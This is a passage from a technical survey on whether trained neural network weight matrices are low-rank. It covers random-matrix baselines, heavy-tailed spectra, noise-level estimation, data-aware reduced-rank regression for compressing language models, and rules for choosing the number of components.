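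Neither test can show that the bulk contains nothing learned. A small random component is enough to make the gaps between a matrix's singular values match the random distribution, whatever else the matrix contains. A learned direction that draws a little on every unit can also have entries that look Gaussian, so the test on directions mostly detects learning concentrated in a few units.

### Differences between types of matrix

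Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, made the same comparison for three language models: BERT, Pythia with 410 million parameters, and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. In all three, the query matrices had many outliers above the upper edge, while the attention-output matrices stayed much closer to the law. In the middle blocks they examined most closely, the key and value matrices of Pythia and Llama also had clear outliers. (A block is one attention layer and the MLP layer after it.)

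In Pythia, block 20 had many more large singular values than block 2, and strong outliers appeared in its value matrix only late in training. Staats and colleagues suggest that blocks near the output receive stronger gradients.

They also found singular values below the lower edge. Pythia's up and down matrices had outliers at both ends of the spectrum, as did BERT's up matrix. Llama had outliers at the low end in its up matrix and its gate matrix, an extra MLP matrix that controls how much of each unit's output passes through, but not in its down matrix. Llama's key and value matrices, which are not square because several query heads share each key and value head, also had low outliers. Under the law, only matrices that are not square have room for such outliers. Their singular values all start well above zero, so training can make some smaller relative to the rest.

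These small outliers are a problem for truncation. The later NeurIPS version of *Small Singular Values Matter* uses the law as a "zero information hypothesis" and treats departures from it at either end of the spectrum as evidence of learning. If this is right, a low-rank approximation can remove some of the directions that training changed most.

The attention-output matrix also stands out in histograms of individual weights. In Conjecture's *basic facts about language models during training*, its entries stay mostly Gaussian throughout training, while those of other matrices quickly become non-Gaussian. The follow-up, *addendum basic facts about language models during training*, notes a small heavy tail even in the attention-output matrix. Histograms are weaker evidence than the spectrum, because shuffling a matrix's entries would destroy any low-rank structure without changing the histogram.

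Outliers are harder to count in embedding matrices. Seddik examined GPT-2's token embeddings (50,257 tokens by 768 dimensions) and found roughly 10 to 30 outliers above a bulk. The singular values of a random table of this shape would all lie between about 196s and 252s, a narrow range because the table has far more rows than columns. The bulk of the real table does not follow the standard Marchenko–Pastur law, so Seddik fitted a generalisation that lets the noise be stronger in some directions than in others. He estimated those differences from the table itself, which makes a close fit less surprising. His count of outliers is plausible, but it assumes that the remaining differences between directions are all noise.

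### Overlap with the activations

An outlier shows that a matrix departs from independent noise, but not that the departure has anything to do with the data. Staats and colleagues tested this with the layer's inputs. They ran text through the model, recorded each layer's input vectors x, and computed the activation covariance matrix

F = average of (x − x̄)(x − x̄)ᵀ,

where x̄ is the mean input. The eigenvectors f₁, f₂, … of F are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the inputs along its direction. For each read direction vₖ of the weight matrix, the overlap is the largest dot product with any eigenvector:

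Oₖ = maxⱼ (vₖ · fⱼ).

An overlap of 1 means that the layer reads along exactly one of these directions. A random direction scores about 0.12 in 768 dimensions and 0.06 in 4,096, rather than zero, because the test takes the maximum over many eigenvectors.

In BERT's block 10, the up matrix had overlaps above 0.5 at both ends of its spectrum and much lower ones in the bulk. Llama's query matrix had higher overlaps for its large outliers. Pythia's attention-output matrix had no outliers in that block and negligible overlaps. *SMoA* repeated the test on layers 5, 15 and 25 of Llama-2-7B and also found that directions outside the bulk overlapped more than those inside it.

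The high overlaps at the top of the spectrum are unsurprising. Gradient steps add multiples of the layer's inputs to the weights, so common input directions build up almost automatically. In Pythia, the large singular directions of every type of matrix already overlapped with the activations after 1,000 updates, but the attention-output matrix later lost most of this overlap.

The result for the smallest singular values is more informative. There, the inputs vary along a recognisable direction but the layer responds to it unusually weakly, which suggests that the layer has learned to suppress that direction. These overlaps appeared only late in Pythia's training. The test still cannot identify what a direction represents, because the eigenvectors are perpendicular by construction and each may mix many features.

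### Heavy-tailed spectra

Martin and Mahoney argue that a signal-plus-noise model describes only small or old networks. In AlexNet, Inception and nearly every other large model they examined, they found no clear bulk edge. Instead, the density of the squared singular values λ seemed to fall off as a power law, λ^(−α), much more slowly than it would for a matrix of independent noise.

Martin and Mahoney's explanation is that training creates strong correlations among the weights at every scale. They model the resulting spectrum with random matrices whose entries are heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an entry of size x falls only as 1/x^(1+μ). When μ is below 4, the spectra of these matrices have no sharp upper edge. They claim only that the trained and random spectra look alike, not that the trained weights are independent draws from such a distribution.

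Martin and Mahoney describe a progression in the spectrum from random-like, to a bulk with a few outliers, to a decaying bulk, and finally to a heavy tail. A small version of AlexNet moved through these stages as they cut the batch size from 500 to 2, and its accuracy on new images improved. Under extreme regularisation, the spectrum collapsed to a few large values.

A power-law tail has no natural place to truncate. If α is 2.5, the number of squared singular values above λ falls as λ^(−1.5), so the k-th largest singular value is proportional to k^(−1/3). If the largest is 100, the second is 79.4, the tenth 46.4, the eleventh 45.0 and the hundredth 21.5. Wherever the analyst cuts, the largest singular value discarded is almost as large as the smallest one kept, and halving the smallest one kept requires keeping eight times as many.

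Thamm and colleagues dispute the power law. They used the Hill estimator, which measures the local slope of the tail on a logarithmic plot. A true power law would give the same slope over a long range, but in most of their networks the slope kept changing. Formal tests of the fit also gave evidence against a power law. These results are a serious objection to describing the spectra by a single exponent α. Martin and Mahoney themselves warn that power-law fits can give spurious results.

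The objection is less helpful to anyone hoping to find a low rank, because a tail that isn't a power law can still decline without a gap. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) lists heavy-tailed spectra in data covariance and activations as well as in weights. If the variance of the data falls off gradually, we have little reason to expect a network trained on that data to have a sharp division between signal and noise.

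### Errors in the estimated noise level

Both edges are proportional to s, which is unknown in a trained matrix. Its value at initialisation is a poor substitute, because weight decay can shrink the initial weights to a few percent of their size, leaving a bulk that consists mostly of accumulated updates.

A common shortcut is to estimate s from the standard deviation of the trained entries, but these include the signal. Suppose a 768 by 3,072 noise matrix gains ten signal components, each of size 322s. They raise the sum of the squared entries by about 44% and the estimated standard deviation to 1.2s, which moves the edges of the bulk from 27.7s and 83.1s to 33.3s and 99.8s. A real outlier at 90s then falls inside the estimated bulk, while about 50 of the noise's singular values fall below the new lower edge and look like small outliers.

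Staats and colleagues set the edges this way because strong regularisation had shrunk some of Llama's matrices, so some of the small outliers could be artefacts. The overlaps are better evidence because calculating them does not require an edge, and noise directions would not be expected to match the activations.

Fitting the edges to the observed spectrum avoids the inflated variance but weakens the test. Thamm and colleagues set the lower edge at the smallest observed singular value and fitted the upper edge and the variance separately. Because the edges and variance are set separately, the curve can match many bulks that independent noise would not produce.

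The noise estimate can also be too low. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) counted outliers in 11 pretrained models. They estimated the noise variance as the median squared singular value divided by 1 + γ, where γ is the longer side of the matrix over the shorter. For a square matrix the divisor is 2, but the correct divisor under the Marchenko–Pastur law is about 0.65, so the estimate is about a third of the true variance. If the standard edge, (1 + √γ)² times the variance, were computed from this estimate, nearly a third of the directions in a square matrix of pure noise would count as signal.

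The table sets some of their averages per layer beside what pure noise would give under the same rule.

| Matrix | Size | Outliers counted | Outliers in noise | Energy in outliers | Same in noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,519 | 1,290 | 88% | 72% |
| Llama-2-7B value | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,392 | 1,290 | 79% | 72% |
| Llama-2-7B output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,393 | 1,290 | 79% | 72% |
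| Llama-3-8B query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,535 | 1,290 | 90% | 72% |
| Llama-3-8B output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,490 | 1,290 | 86% | 72% |
| Llama-3-8B key | 1,024 × 4,096 | 341 | 140 | 75% | 25% |
| Llama-3-8B value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 219 | 140 | 43% | 25% |

Most of the counted outliers could therefore be noise. The count for the value matrix falls from 1,392 in Llama-2 to 219 in Llama-3, and Dewage and colleagues conclude that value matrices have much less structure in models whose query heads share value heads. But the change of shape alone would reduce the count for a purely random matrix from 1,290 to 140. Relative to noise, the Llama-3 value matrix has more structure than the Llama-2 one.

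Their finding that query matrices differ more from random matrices than output matrices do still holds after the correction, and it agrees with Staats and colleagues. But the gap is small in Llama-3-8B, and that model's output matrices look less random here than in the earlier work.

### Uneven and correlated entries

Rows of unequal size may explain part of that difference, because the Marchenko–Pastur law assumes that every entry has the same variance. Dewage and colleagues found that a few dimensions of the residual stream have unusually large weights in layer after layer. In Llama-2-7B, one of them stands out in the output matrices of all 32 layers. If one row of a 768 by 3,072 random matrix has entries three times as large as the rest, its length is about 166s, which produces an outlier far above the edge at 83.1s. The network may well have learned such a row, but the outlier reflects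 the scale of one coordinate and does not show how coordinates combine.

A simple check is to shuffle the entries within each row and recompute the singular values. Shuffling preserves each row's norm but breaks up any pattern shared between rows, so any outliers that remain come from the row norms alone. Shuffling within each column instead checks for outliers that come from the column norms.

Products of matrices break the assumption of independent entries even before training. The entries of a query-key product are correlated because they are all sums over the same two sets of weights. *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention* (Hayase, Collins and Karakida) makes this objection to earlier work that applied the law to attention by treating the entries as independent.

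The error can be very large. For example, a head of GPT-2 size has query and key matrices of 64 by 768. If their entries are random with standard deviation 1, their 768 by 768 product has entries of standard deviation 8, and the law for independent entries puts the upper edge at 2 × 8 × √768, or about 443. But all the product's energy is in only 64 nonzero singular values, which lie between about 470 and 1,100. An analyst who used the law would therefore classify all 64 as signal, even though the weights are random.

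The remedy is to simulate the product and compare the spectra of trained heads with the simulated one. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* runs this simulation for GPT-2's dimensions and finds a spectrum shaped much like the Marchenko–Pastur curve but somewhat wider.

### Function hidden in the bulk

Even with the right baseline, a bulk that matches noise may be useful to the network. In an example from Thamm and colleagues, a network with random weights labels a set of inputs, and a second network of the same design learns to reproduce those labels perfectly by recovering the weights. The second network's weights are all learned, yet they match random-matrix predictions exactly because the weights it recovered were random.

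A network can also depend on weights that it never learned. Staats and colleagues trained an image classifier with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values, and it reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 53.5% when they trained all layers. The later layers had adapted to those particular random weights, and removing the smaller singular values from the frozen layers reduced the network's accuracy to chance. In language models, Dewage and colleagues found that removing directions they had classed as bulk lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 6 to 13 points.

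Learned connections can also be too weak to produce outliers. In the 768 by 3,072 matrix, a connection of size 30s is below the threshold of 39.2s, but it can still affect the output whenever an input points along its read direction. A few hundred such connections would widen the bulk slightly without producing outliers, so an analyst who counted outliers would report a rank of zero.

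## Fitting low-rank components by regularised regression

Counting outliers gives at most the number of components. To find the components themselves, an analyst fits a low-rank matrix C either to the entries of W or to W's outputs on a sample of inputs. The two methods can select different components from the same matrix, and fitting to outputs usually degrades the network far less.

### Matching the weights

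The standard convex fit minimises

½‖W − C‖² + λ × (nuclear norm of C),

where ‖·‖² is again the sum of squared entries and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Chen, Dong and Chan (2012), in *Reduced rank regression via adaptive nuclear norm penalization*, trace the solution to von Neumann's trace inequality. Expanding the square produces the sum of products of matching entries of W and C, and the inequality says that this sum is at most σ₁c₁ + σ₂c₂ + …, where the cᵢ are the singular values of C. C reaches the limit when it has the same singular directions as W. That leaves a separate problem for each singular value, which is to minimise ½(σᵢ − cᵢ)² + λcᵢ with cᵢ ≥ 0. The answer is σᵢ − λ, or zero if that is negative.

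This rule is known as soft thresholding. It is the same shrinkage that weight decay applied to the two-layer linear network.

One can instead add a fixed penalty μ for each unit of rank. Dropping a component then raises the error by σᵢ²/2 and lowers the penalty by μ, so the best fit keeps every component with σᵢ above √(2μ) at full size, which is ordinary truncation. Chen and colleagues also propose a compromise, the adaptive nuclear norm, which weights the penalty on each singular value by a negative power of its size, so that large values shrink less. This penalty is not convex, but they prove that the fitting problem still has an exact solution. The table compares the fits to the example matrix with singular values 10, 6, 2, 1 and 1. All three penalties are set to remove singular values below 1.5 (for the nuclear norm, λ = 1.5), and the adaptive one uses the power −2.

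| Penalty | Singular values of C | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 10, 6, 2, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Adaptive nuclear norm | 9.97, 5.91, 1.16, 0, 0 | 2.72 |
| Nuclear norm | 8.5, 4.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 8.75 |

Shrinking the surviving components makes sense only if W contains noise, which inflates small components more than large ones. By the earlier formula for outliers in a 768 by 3,072 matrix, noise adds 30s to a component of size 60s but only about 6s to one of size 300s. Subtracting the same amount from both would therefore correct one of them badly. The adaptive penalty is closer to the right pattern.

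Chen and colleagues compared the penalties on simulated regressions with a 25 by 25 coefficient matrix of rank 10, tuning each for the best predictions. With a fairly strong signal and nearly uncorrelated inputs, the rank penalty gave rank 10 in all 500 runs. The nuclear norm never did, and its solutions had an average rank of 15.4 and a higher prediction error (18.6 against 16.4). With a weak signal and strongly correlated inputs, the nuclear norm predicted much better (7.8 against 12.2), but neither penalty came close to the true rank. The nuclear norm is therefore a reasonable way to remove noise, but the rank of its solution is a poor estimate of the number of components, even after careful tuning.

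### Matching the outputs

Reduced-rank regression predicts a layer's outputs from its inputs with a coefficient matrix of limited rank. Let the columns of X be N input vectors and the columns of Y the matching outputs, both with their means subtracted. The layer's bias term can absorb the means. The method minimises ‖Y − CX‖² over matrices C of rank at most r.

Let Ĉ be the ordinary least-squares solution, with no limit on rank. Its residuals are uncorrelated with the inputs, so the error splits into two parts:

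‖Y − CX‖² = ‖Y − ĈX‖² + ‖(Ĉ − C)X‖².

Only the last term depends on C. With F = XXᵀ/N, the covariance matrix of the inputs, this term equals N‖(Ĉ − C)F^½‖². If F is invertible, multiplying C by F^½ doesn't change its rank. The problem is then the one that the Eckart–Young theorem solves, and the best CF^½ is the truncated SVD of ĈF^½. Multiplying by the inverse of F^½ gives

C = [ĈF^½]ᵣ F^(−½),

where [·]ᵣ means truncation to rank r.

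A trained network's outputs contain no noise, because Y equals WX exactly. Ordinary regression therefore returns Ĉ = W, and the solution truncates WF^½ instead of W, so the data only determine how much weight each input direction gets.

Take W = diag(3, 1), a layer that multiplies its first input by 3 and its second by 1. Let the inputs be uncorrelated, with standard deviations 0.1 and 1. Truncating W to rank 1 keeps the first direction and 90% of the energy. But WF^½ = diag(0.3, 1), so the first direction supplies only 0.09 of a total output variance of 1.09, or 8%. Plain truncation therefore has a mean squared output error of 1, compared with 0.09 for reduced-rank regression, which keeps the second direction.

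Current compression methods for language models build on this estimator. The best known, SVD-LLM, replaces F^½ with a Cholesky factor, a triangular matrix S with SSᵀ = XXᵀ, which gives the same C and is easier to compute. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) repeats the derivation in a few lines. The practical benefit, as *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026) points out, is that each singular value of WS, unlike those of W, equals the output error caused by dropping that component alone.

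Parkina and Rakhuba (2025), in *COALA*, give another form of the solution, C = UᵣUᵣᵀW, where Uᵣ holds the first r left singular vectors of WX, which are the principal components of the outputs. Truncating W with weights from the input covariance is therefore the same as keeping the output directions with the most variance. The methods that papers describe as "input whitening" and "feature approximation" are often the same estimator.

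The estimator can also account for some outputs mattering more than others to the final prediction. If A is a matrix that weights output errors, one truncates AWF^½ and then undoes both weightings. If errors in the second output of the example count only a fifth as much, the contributions become 0.3 and 0.2, so the first direction is again the one to keep. *IO-SVD* (2026) derives such a weighting from a second-order approximation to the change in the model's predicted probabilities.

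### Low-rank features and full-rank weights

Yu and Wu (2023) argued in *Compressing Transformers* for fitting outputs, on the grounds that features are low-rank but weights are not. They passed the ImageNet validation images through DeiT-B, an image transformer, and counted how many directions held 90% of the energy in two layers of every block. The outputs needed the smallest share of the directions, while the weight matrices were nearly full rank. *Adaptive Feature-based Low-Rank Compression of Large Language Models via Bayesian Optimization* (2024) and *Lillama* (2024) report the same contrast in language models.

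Yu and Wu's main comparison overstates the benefit of fitting outputs, because their full method also chooses a separate rank for each layer. Their ablations separate the two changes. The table shows results before fine-tuning, for the image classifier Swin-B with a third of its parameters removed and for a language model trained on Wikipedia text with a fifth removed.

| Ranks | Fitted to | Swin-B accuracy (%) | Language model perplexity |
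|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | – | 83.47 | 18.66 |
| Half in every layer | weights | 74.30 | 29.76 |
| Half in every layer | outputs | 78.16 | 22.55 |
| Chosen per layer | weights | 80.24 | 122.41 |
| Chosen per layer | outputs | 81.15 | 22.34 |

Fitting outputs instead of weights helps in every case. But in Swin-B, choosing the ranks well helps more than changing the target, which makes a difference of only 0.9 points once the ranks are well chosen. The target matters far more in the language model. The comparison in the last two rows slightly favours fitting outputs, because Yu and Wu chose the per-layer ranks for that fit.

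The fit needs little data as long as the sample resembles the test set. The compressed Swin-B scored 81.21% when fitted on 1,000 ImageNet images and 81.22% when fitted on all 1.28 million.

Low-rank structure depends partly on the data. In *Understanding Transformers for Time Series*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) prove that low-rank matrices can accurately approximate the query, key and value matrices of an attention layer when the layer's inputs are close to low-rank. They also show that high-rank inputs can make these matrices incompressible. Time-series models turn short runs of numbers into vectors with hundreds of dimensions, so their inputs span very few directions. Yu and colleagues compressed one such model, Chronos, and cut its memory use by 81% and its running time by 65% without losing accuracy. They also found that the early layers compress best, because the rank of the activations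 grows with depth as nonlinear layers mix the inputs.

In the same paper, Yu and colleagues describe text and image inputs as high-rank. This can be consistent with Yu and Wu's findings because the two papers measure rank differently. Yu and colleagues measure the embedded inputs and count every singular value above a small fraction of the largest, while Yu and Wu measure activations inside the network and ignore the last 10% of the energy. A matrix with a long tail of small singular values is high-rank by the first measure but can be low-rank by the second. Text activations are more concentrated than the weights but much less concentrated than time-series activations.

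### Utilised rank

Garg, Koguchi and colleagues (2024) proposed a data-aware measure of rank in *Revealing the Utilized Rank of Subspaces of Learning in Neural Networks*. For each layer, they find the main directions of the inputs and outputs and project W onto both. They use a binary search to find the smallest sets of directions that lower validation accuracy by no more than a set tolerance, usually 0.1 percentage points per projection. The rank of the projected matrix is the layer's utilised rank. The network's mean utilisation is this rank divided by the maximum possible rank, averaged over layers.

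On ImageNet, mean utilisation was 35% for the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and 20% for the larger ViT-L/16. The unprojected weights of these models had 94% and 81% of full rank. The reduced networks had 48% and 25% of the original parameters and, after fine-tuning, had lost at most 0.2 points of accuracy. Utilisation for these two models is at the low end of the results, compared with 49% for DeiT-Base, 60% for ResNet-50, 66% for Swin-Base and 86% for DeiT-Tiny.

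These figures depend on fine-tuning. A tolerance of 0.1 points for each of two projections per layer allows a 50-layer network to lose about 10 points in total, which further training then has to recover. The utilised rank is thus the rank at which further training can recover the loss, and the original weights may depend on more directions. The utilised rank also varies with the tolerance. ViT-B/16 kept 76% of its parameters at 0.01 points and 31% at 0.5 points.

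Pretraining also affects utilisation. A vision transformer pretrained on a much broader set of images, with only its last layer adapted to ImageNet, had a utilisation of 69%, about twice that of the one trained on ImageNet from scratch. This fits the idea that the measure reflects how much of a network a particular dataset exercises.

Projecting inputs and outputs separately can also be less efficient than reduced-rank regression, because an input direction with little variance can still matter if W amplifies it strongly. With W = diag(30, 1) and the same input standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, keeping only the input direction with the most variance discards a contribution of 3 to the output and keeps a contribution of 1. Reduced-rank regression accounts for both variance and amplification, so at any given rank its output error on the sample is no higher than that of separate projection.

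### Ridge penalties for scarce or collinear inputs

The formula for C requires the inverse of F^½, which does not exist if some input direction has no variance in the sample. This always happens when there are fewer samples than input dimensions. Nearly collinear inputs cause a similar problem, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies rounding errors.

Computing XXᵀ makes the errors worse because it squares the singular values of X. Values of 1 and 0.0001 become 1 and 0.00000001, and single-precision arithmetic loses the smaller one next to the larger. Parkina and Rakhuba found a sharp drop in the smallest singular values of the inputs to an early query matrix in a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Methods that form XXᵀ had large errors for that matrix at every rank. Parkina and Rakhuba's method uses UᵣUᵣᵀW, which needs no inverse. It obtains Uᵣ from a QR decomposition,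 a stable way to factor X without forming XXᵀ.

Stable arithmetic cannot supply missing data, so they also add a ridge penalty and minimise

‖(W − C)X‖² + μ‖W − C‖².

Adding the penalty is equivalent to appending √μ times the identity matrix to X, as if the sample also contained one small input along each coordinate. When averaged over the samples, the penalty adds the same constant to every input variance.

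In the example with W = diag(3, 1), adding μ to each variance makes the squared contributions 9(0.01 + μ) and 1 + μ, which are equal at μ = 0.114. Below that value the fit keeps the second direction, as data-aware truncation does, and above it the fit keeps the first, as ordinary truncation of W does. Increasing the ridge penalty therefore moves the fit gradually from data-aware truncation towards ordinary truncation.

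Classical ridge regression instead penalises ‖C‖², which pulls the coefficients towards zero. Chen and colleagues describe a reduced-rank version that also appends small inputs to the sample but sets their outputs to zero. This makes sense when the true coefficients are unknown. For a trained layer, W gives the correct output for any input, so there is no reason to set the appended outputs to zero.

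Parkina and Rakhuba tested the stable arithmetic and the penalty separately on a compressed Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Averaged over seven question-answering tasks, SVD-LLM scored 42.7%, the inversion-free method 43.3%, and the inversion-free method with a ridge penalty 45.1%. The uncompressed model scored 57.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from the penalty, which keeps the approximation close to W in directions that the sample covers poorly.

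They also prove that the difference between the ridge and unpenalised solutions shrinks in proportion to μ, but the constant grows as the gap between the r-th and next squared singular values of WX narrows. In a spectrum without gaps, a small change in μ can change which components the fit selects. This is harmless for compression, because the components that swap places contribute almost equally, but it is a problem for interpreting them.

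### Errors that build up across layers

Compressing the early layers changes the inputs to later layers, so they no longer match the inputs used for the fit. *Understanding Calibration and Truncation Error Propagation in Training-Free Low-Rank Compression for LLMs* (Odema, De Micheli and colleagues, 2026) measures this drift in Llama-3.2-3B. The squared error in the activations, relative to their size, was about 0.01 at layer 5 and 0.27 at the final layer.

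*AA-SVD* (2026) handles the drift by regressing the original outputs WX on the new inputs X′. The least-squares solution, WXX′ᵀ(X′X′ᵀ)⁻¹, differs from W, so the regression now corrects errors as well as weighting directions. For example, if earlier compression has shrunk an input to 80% of its original size, the regression multiplies the matching weights by 1.25.

Odema and colleagues compared several methods on five multiple-choice tasks, without retraining. The table shows average accuracy for two 8-billion-parameter models. SVD-LLM fits each matrix separately, while UniQL fits related matrices within a block together. The corrected version also updates the inputs and the allocation of rank between layers.

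| Model | Parameters removed | SVD-LLM | UniQL | UniQL, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (original 74.0) | 15% | 57.8 | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| | 30% | 43.8 | 63.2 | 63.7 |
| | 40% | 39.3 | 56.1 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-8B (original 71.9) | 15% | 63.1 | 66.0 | 66.3 |
| | 30% | 54.1 | 55.7 | 56.6 |
| | 40% | 43.0 | 47.2 | 47.2 |

At 40% compression, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix keeps a rank of about 1,229, or 30% of its directions. SVD-LLM picks the approximation of this rank that best preserves each layer's outputs on the sample, yet the resulting Llama model scores little better on these tasks than guessing, which would score about 35. This is strong evidence that the individual matrices of a language model are not low-rank, even when the approximation error is weighted by the data. Further training might recover much of the loss, as it did for the vision transformers, but it would change the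 weights.

Correcting the inputs helped less than fitting matrices together, and on Qwen2.5-32B it lowered average accuracy from 59.8% to 57.4%. Odema and colleagues suggest that larger models are more resistant to the drift.

### Recovery guarantees

Zhang and Saab (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Low-Rank Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, ask when a data-aware fit finds a true low-rank matrix. They assume that a network with low-rank weights exists, and that the trained network's outputs (before the nonlinear function) equal that network's outputs plus noise. In the simplest case, the hidden matrix M has rank r exactly, the noise is independent across samples and outputs with variance σ², and any remaining mismatch has size ε. With N samples, n inputs and m outputs, the mean squared error in reproducing M's outputs is then, with high probability, at most a constant times

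r(m + n)σ²/(Nm) + ε.

The numerator of the noise term contains r(m + n), the number of values needed to store the factors, and the denominator is the number of observed output values. For a rank-50 matrix with 768 inputs, 3,072 outputs and 100,000 samples, the noise term is σ²/1,600 times the unknown constant.

Another theorem allows M's outputs to be only approximately low-rank, with bounded noise. The error bound then scales as √(r(N + m)/(Nm)), which approaches √(r/m) as the sample grows. For r = 50 and m = 3,072, this limit is 0.13, so more data alone cannot bring the bound to zero. The last theorem adds Gaussian noise and the nonlinear function ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Its bound has the same form with an extra logarithmic factor.

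Truncating W alone has no such guarantee, because the error then includes the discarded part of W multiplied by the inputs, and the assumptions do not bound that product. The diag(3, 1) example shows that this error can be large.

However, the assumption of independent noise is hard to accept. In the first layer, both networks receive the same inputs, so the difference between their outputs is W − M applied to those inputs. This is a fixed linear function of the inputs, so it cannot behave like independent noise on each sample. With many more samples than input dimensions, nearly all the supposed noise would have to count towards ε, which does not shrink as N grows. The theorems explain why using the data can help, but they cannot establish that a trained layer has an underlying low-rank matrix.

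### Sparse entries and dictionaries of rank-one pieces

A few unusually large weights can raise the rank of an otherwise low-rank matrix. Suppose every entry of a 100 by 100 matrix is 1, so its rank is one, and training adds 50 to ten entries, no two in the same row or column. The nonzero singular values are then 108.5, 50 (nine times) and 41.5, so the rank rises to 11. Storing all eleven components takes 2,200 numbers, while storing one component and a list of the ten exceptions takes about 230.

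Low-rank plus sparse methods write W as L + S, where L has low rank and S has few nonzero entries. The classical version, robust principal component analysis, minimises the nuclear norm of L plus a multiple of the sum of the absolute values of S's entries. Because solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, *Hierarchical Sparse Plus Low Rank Compression of LLM* (2026) describes a faster approach that moves the largest entries into S and applies an SVD to the rest. In the example, moving the ten entries of 51 into S leaves zeros where there should be ones, so the remainder doesn't have rank one. Its leading singular value is 99.9, followed by ten values near 1. Refitting L and S in turn corrects the misplaced zeros.

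For language models, *HASSLE-free* (2025) alternates between fitting the two parts, matching a layer's outputs instead of its weights. *3BASiL* (2026) adds a term that keeps the result near the original weights, much like the ridge penalty above. The survey *Compression Trinity* (2026) describes an experiment in which the combined form gave a better trade-off between size and accuracy than either part alone.

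The split into low-rank and sparse parts is not always meaningful. A single large entry is both sparse and rank one, so it could belong to either part. *Sparse corruption in low-rank matrix inference* (2025) derives when a low-rank part can be distinguished from a random sparse background, but notes that real weights have much more structure than its model.

The lasso offers another approach if the analyst already has candidate components. It takes a dictionary of rank-one matrices P₁, P₂, …, each of size one, and minimises

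½‖W − Σ cₖPₖ‖² + λ Σ |cₖ|.

The lasso penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. If the dictionary consists of the singular components of W, the regression reduces to soft thresholding of the singular values. Penalising the nuclear norm is equivalent to a lasso whose dictionary contains every rank-one matrix of unit norm.

The dictionary's pieces need not be perpendicular, which matters if a network's real connections are not perpendicular either. Let W = 3P₁ + P₂, where the cosine between the two read directions is 0.8 and the cosine between the two write directions is 0.5. P₁ and P₂ overlap by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. With λ = 0.6, the lasso reduces both coefficients by 0.6/1.4, giving 2.57 and 0.57 on the correct pieces. The SVD returns singular values of 3.49 and 0.45. Its second read direction is about 60 degrees from that of P₂, because it must be perpendicular to the SVD's first read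 direction.

However, the lasso can only select from the pieces it is given, and it may keep the wrong ones when pieces overlap heavily. Finding a suitable dictionary of pieces is harder than selecting from one, and methods that learn more components than the rank of W are intended to find such a dictionary.

### Inputs outside the sample

A data-aware fit holds only for inputs like those in the sample. Plain truncation of W guarantees an output error of at most σᵣ₊₁ for every input of length one. Reduced-rank regression has a lower average error but lacks this guarantee. In the diag(3, 1) example, its rank-one fit returns zero for the input (1, 0), where the correct output has length 3. The error from plain truncation is at most 1 for any input of length one.

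Language models receive many kinds of input, but calibration samples are usually small. Odema and colleagues fitted their compressed models to 128 samples from an instruction dataset. They cite studies in which compressed models kept more of their ability when the calibration text resembled the pretraining text. *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* argues against applying one fixed approximation to all inputs and instead selects ranks for each prompt.

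A compressed model also generates text that the original would not have, and that text then becomes part of its input. *GA-SVD* (2026) therefore compresses a model once with ordinary input weighting, generates text with the compressed model, and uses the activations and gradients from that text to fit the final version.

Average accuracy can hide uneven damage from compression. Parkina and Rakhuba compressed the language model Mistral-7B to 80% of its size using a ridge penalty. Its average on seven commonsense tasks fell from 71.2% to 63.5%, but its score on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, fell from 62.5% to 41.2%. The calibration text may barely cover some MMLU subjects, though MMLU scores may also be more sensitive to any compression.

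Rare features are the most serious difficulty for interpretability. An input with a standard deviation of 0.1 could always vary slightly, or it could be a feature that is absent from 9,999 tokens in every 10,000 and has size 10 on the remaining one. The variance is 0.01 in both cases, so reduced-rank regression treats them identically. If W multiplies the rare feature by 3, dropping it adds very little to the average error but removes an output of size 30 on the tokens where the feature appears.

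## Choosing the number of components

Every fit in the previous section requires the analyst to choose a rank or a penalty. Statisticians have many rules for this choice, but they designed most of them for measured data, where a matrix is a true signal plus measurement error. A trained weight matrix has no measurement error, and its exact rank is almost always full. The analyst therefore has to decide what counts as noise before using a rule that separates signal from noise.

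### What counts as noise in a weight matrix

Noise could mean whatever remains of the random initial weights, W₀. If the developer saved W₀, the analyst can estimate how much of it remains in the trained weights W by regressing the entries of W on those of W₀, and then subtract that part. But a network can learn to depend on its initial weights, as the image classifier with two frozen random layers did.

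Noise could also mean variation between training runs. The analyst trains the network again with a different random seed and treats only the structure that appears in both runs as signal. This is the closest analogue of measurement error, but it requires at least one more training run. Hidden units are also ordered differently in each run, so the analyst has to align the two weight matrices before comparing them. Starting both runs from the same initial weights W₀ makes alignment easier, but whatever remains of W₀ after training then appears in both runs and counts as signal.

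A third option is to call part of the matrix noise if removing it does not affect the loss. This definition involves no randomness, and whether a part counts as noise depends on the data and the other layers. The same part can be noise under this definition but not under the other two, or the reverse. In Llama-3-8B, Dewage and colleagues removed 7,013 singular values from the bulk of the value matrices, about a quarter of those they had classed as random-like. The model's MMLU score fell from 66.0% to 25.4%, about what guessing would give.

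Most of the rules below assume independent random noise, which fits the first two definitions better than the third.

### Cut-offs on the singular values

The simplest rule is the energy threshold, which keeps the fewest components that hold a set share of the total energy, usually 90% to 99%. It needs no noise model, but it assumes that the size of a component measures its importance.

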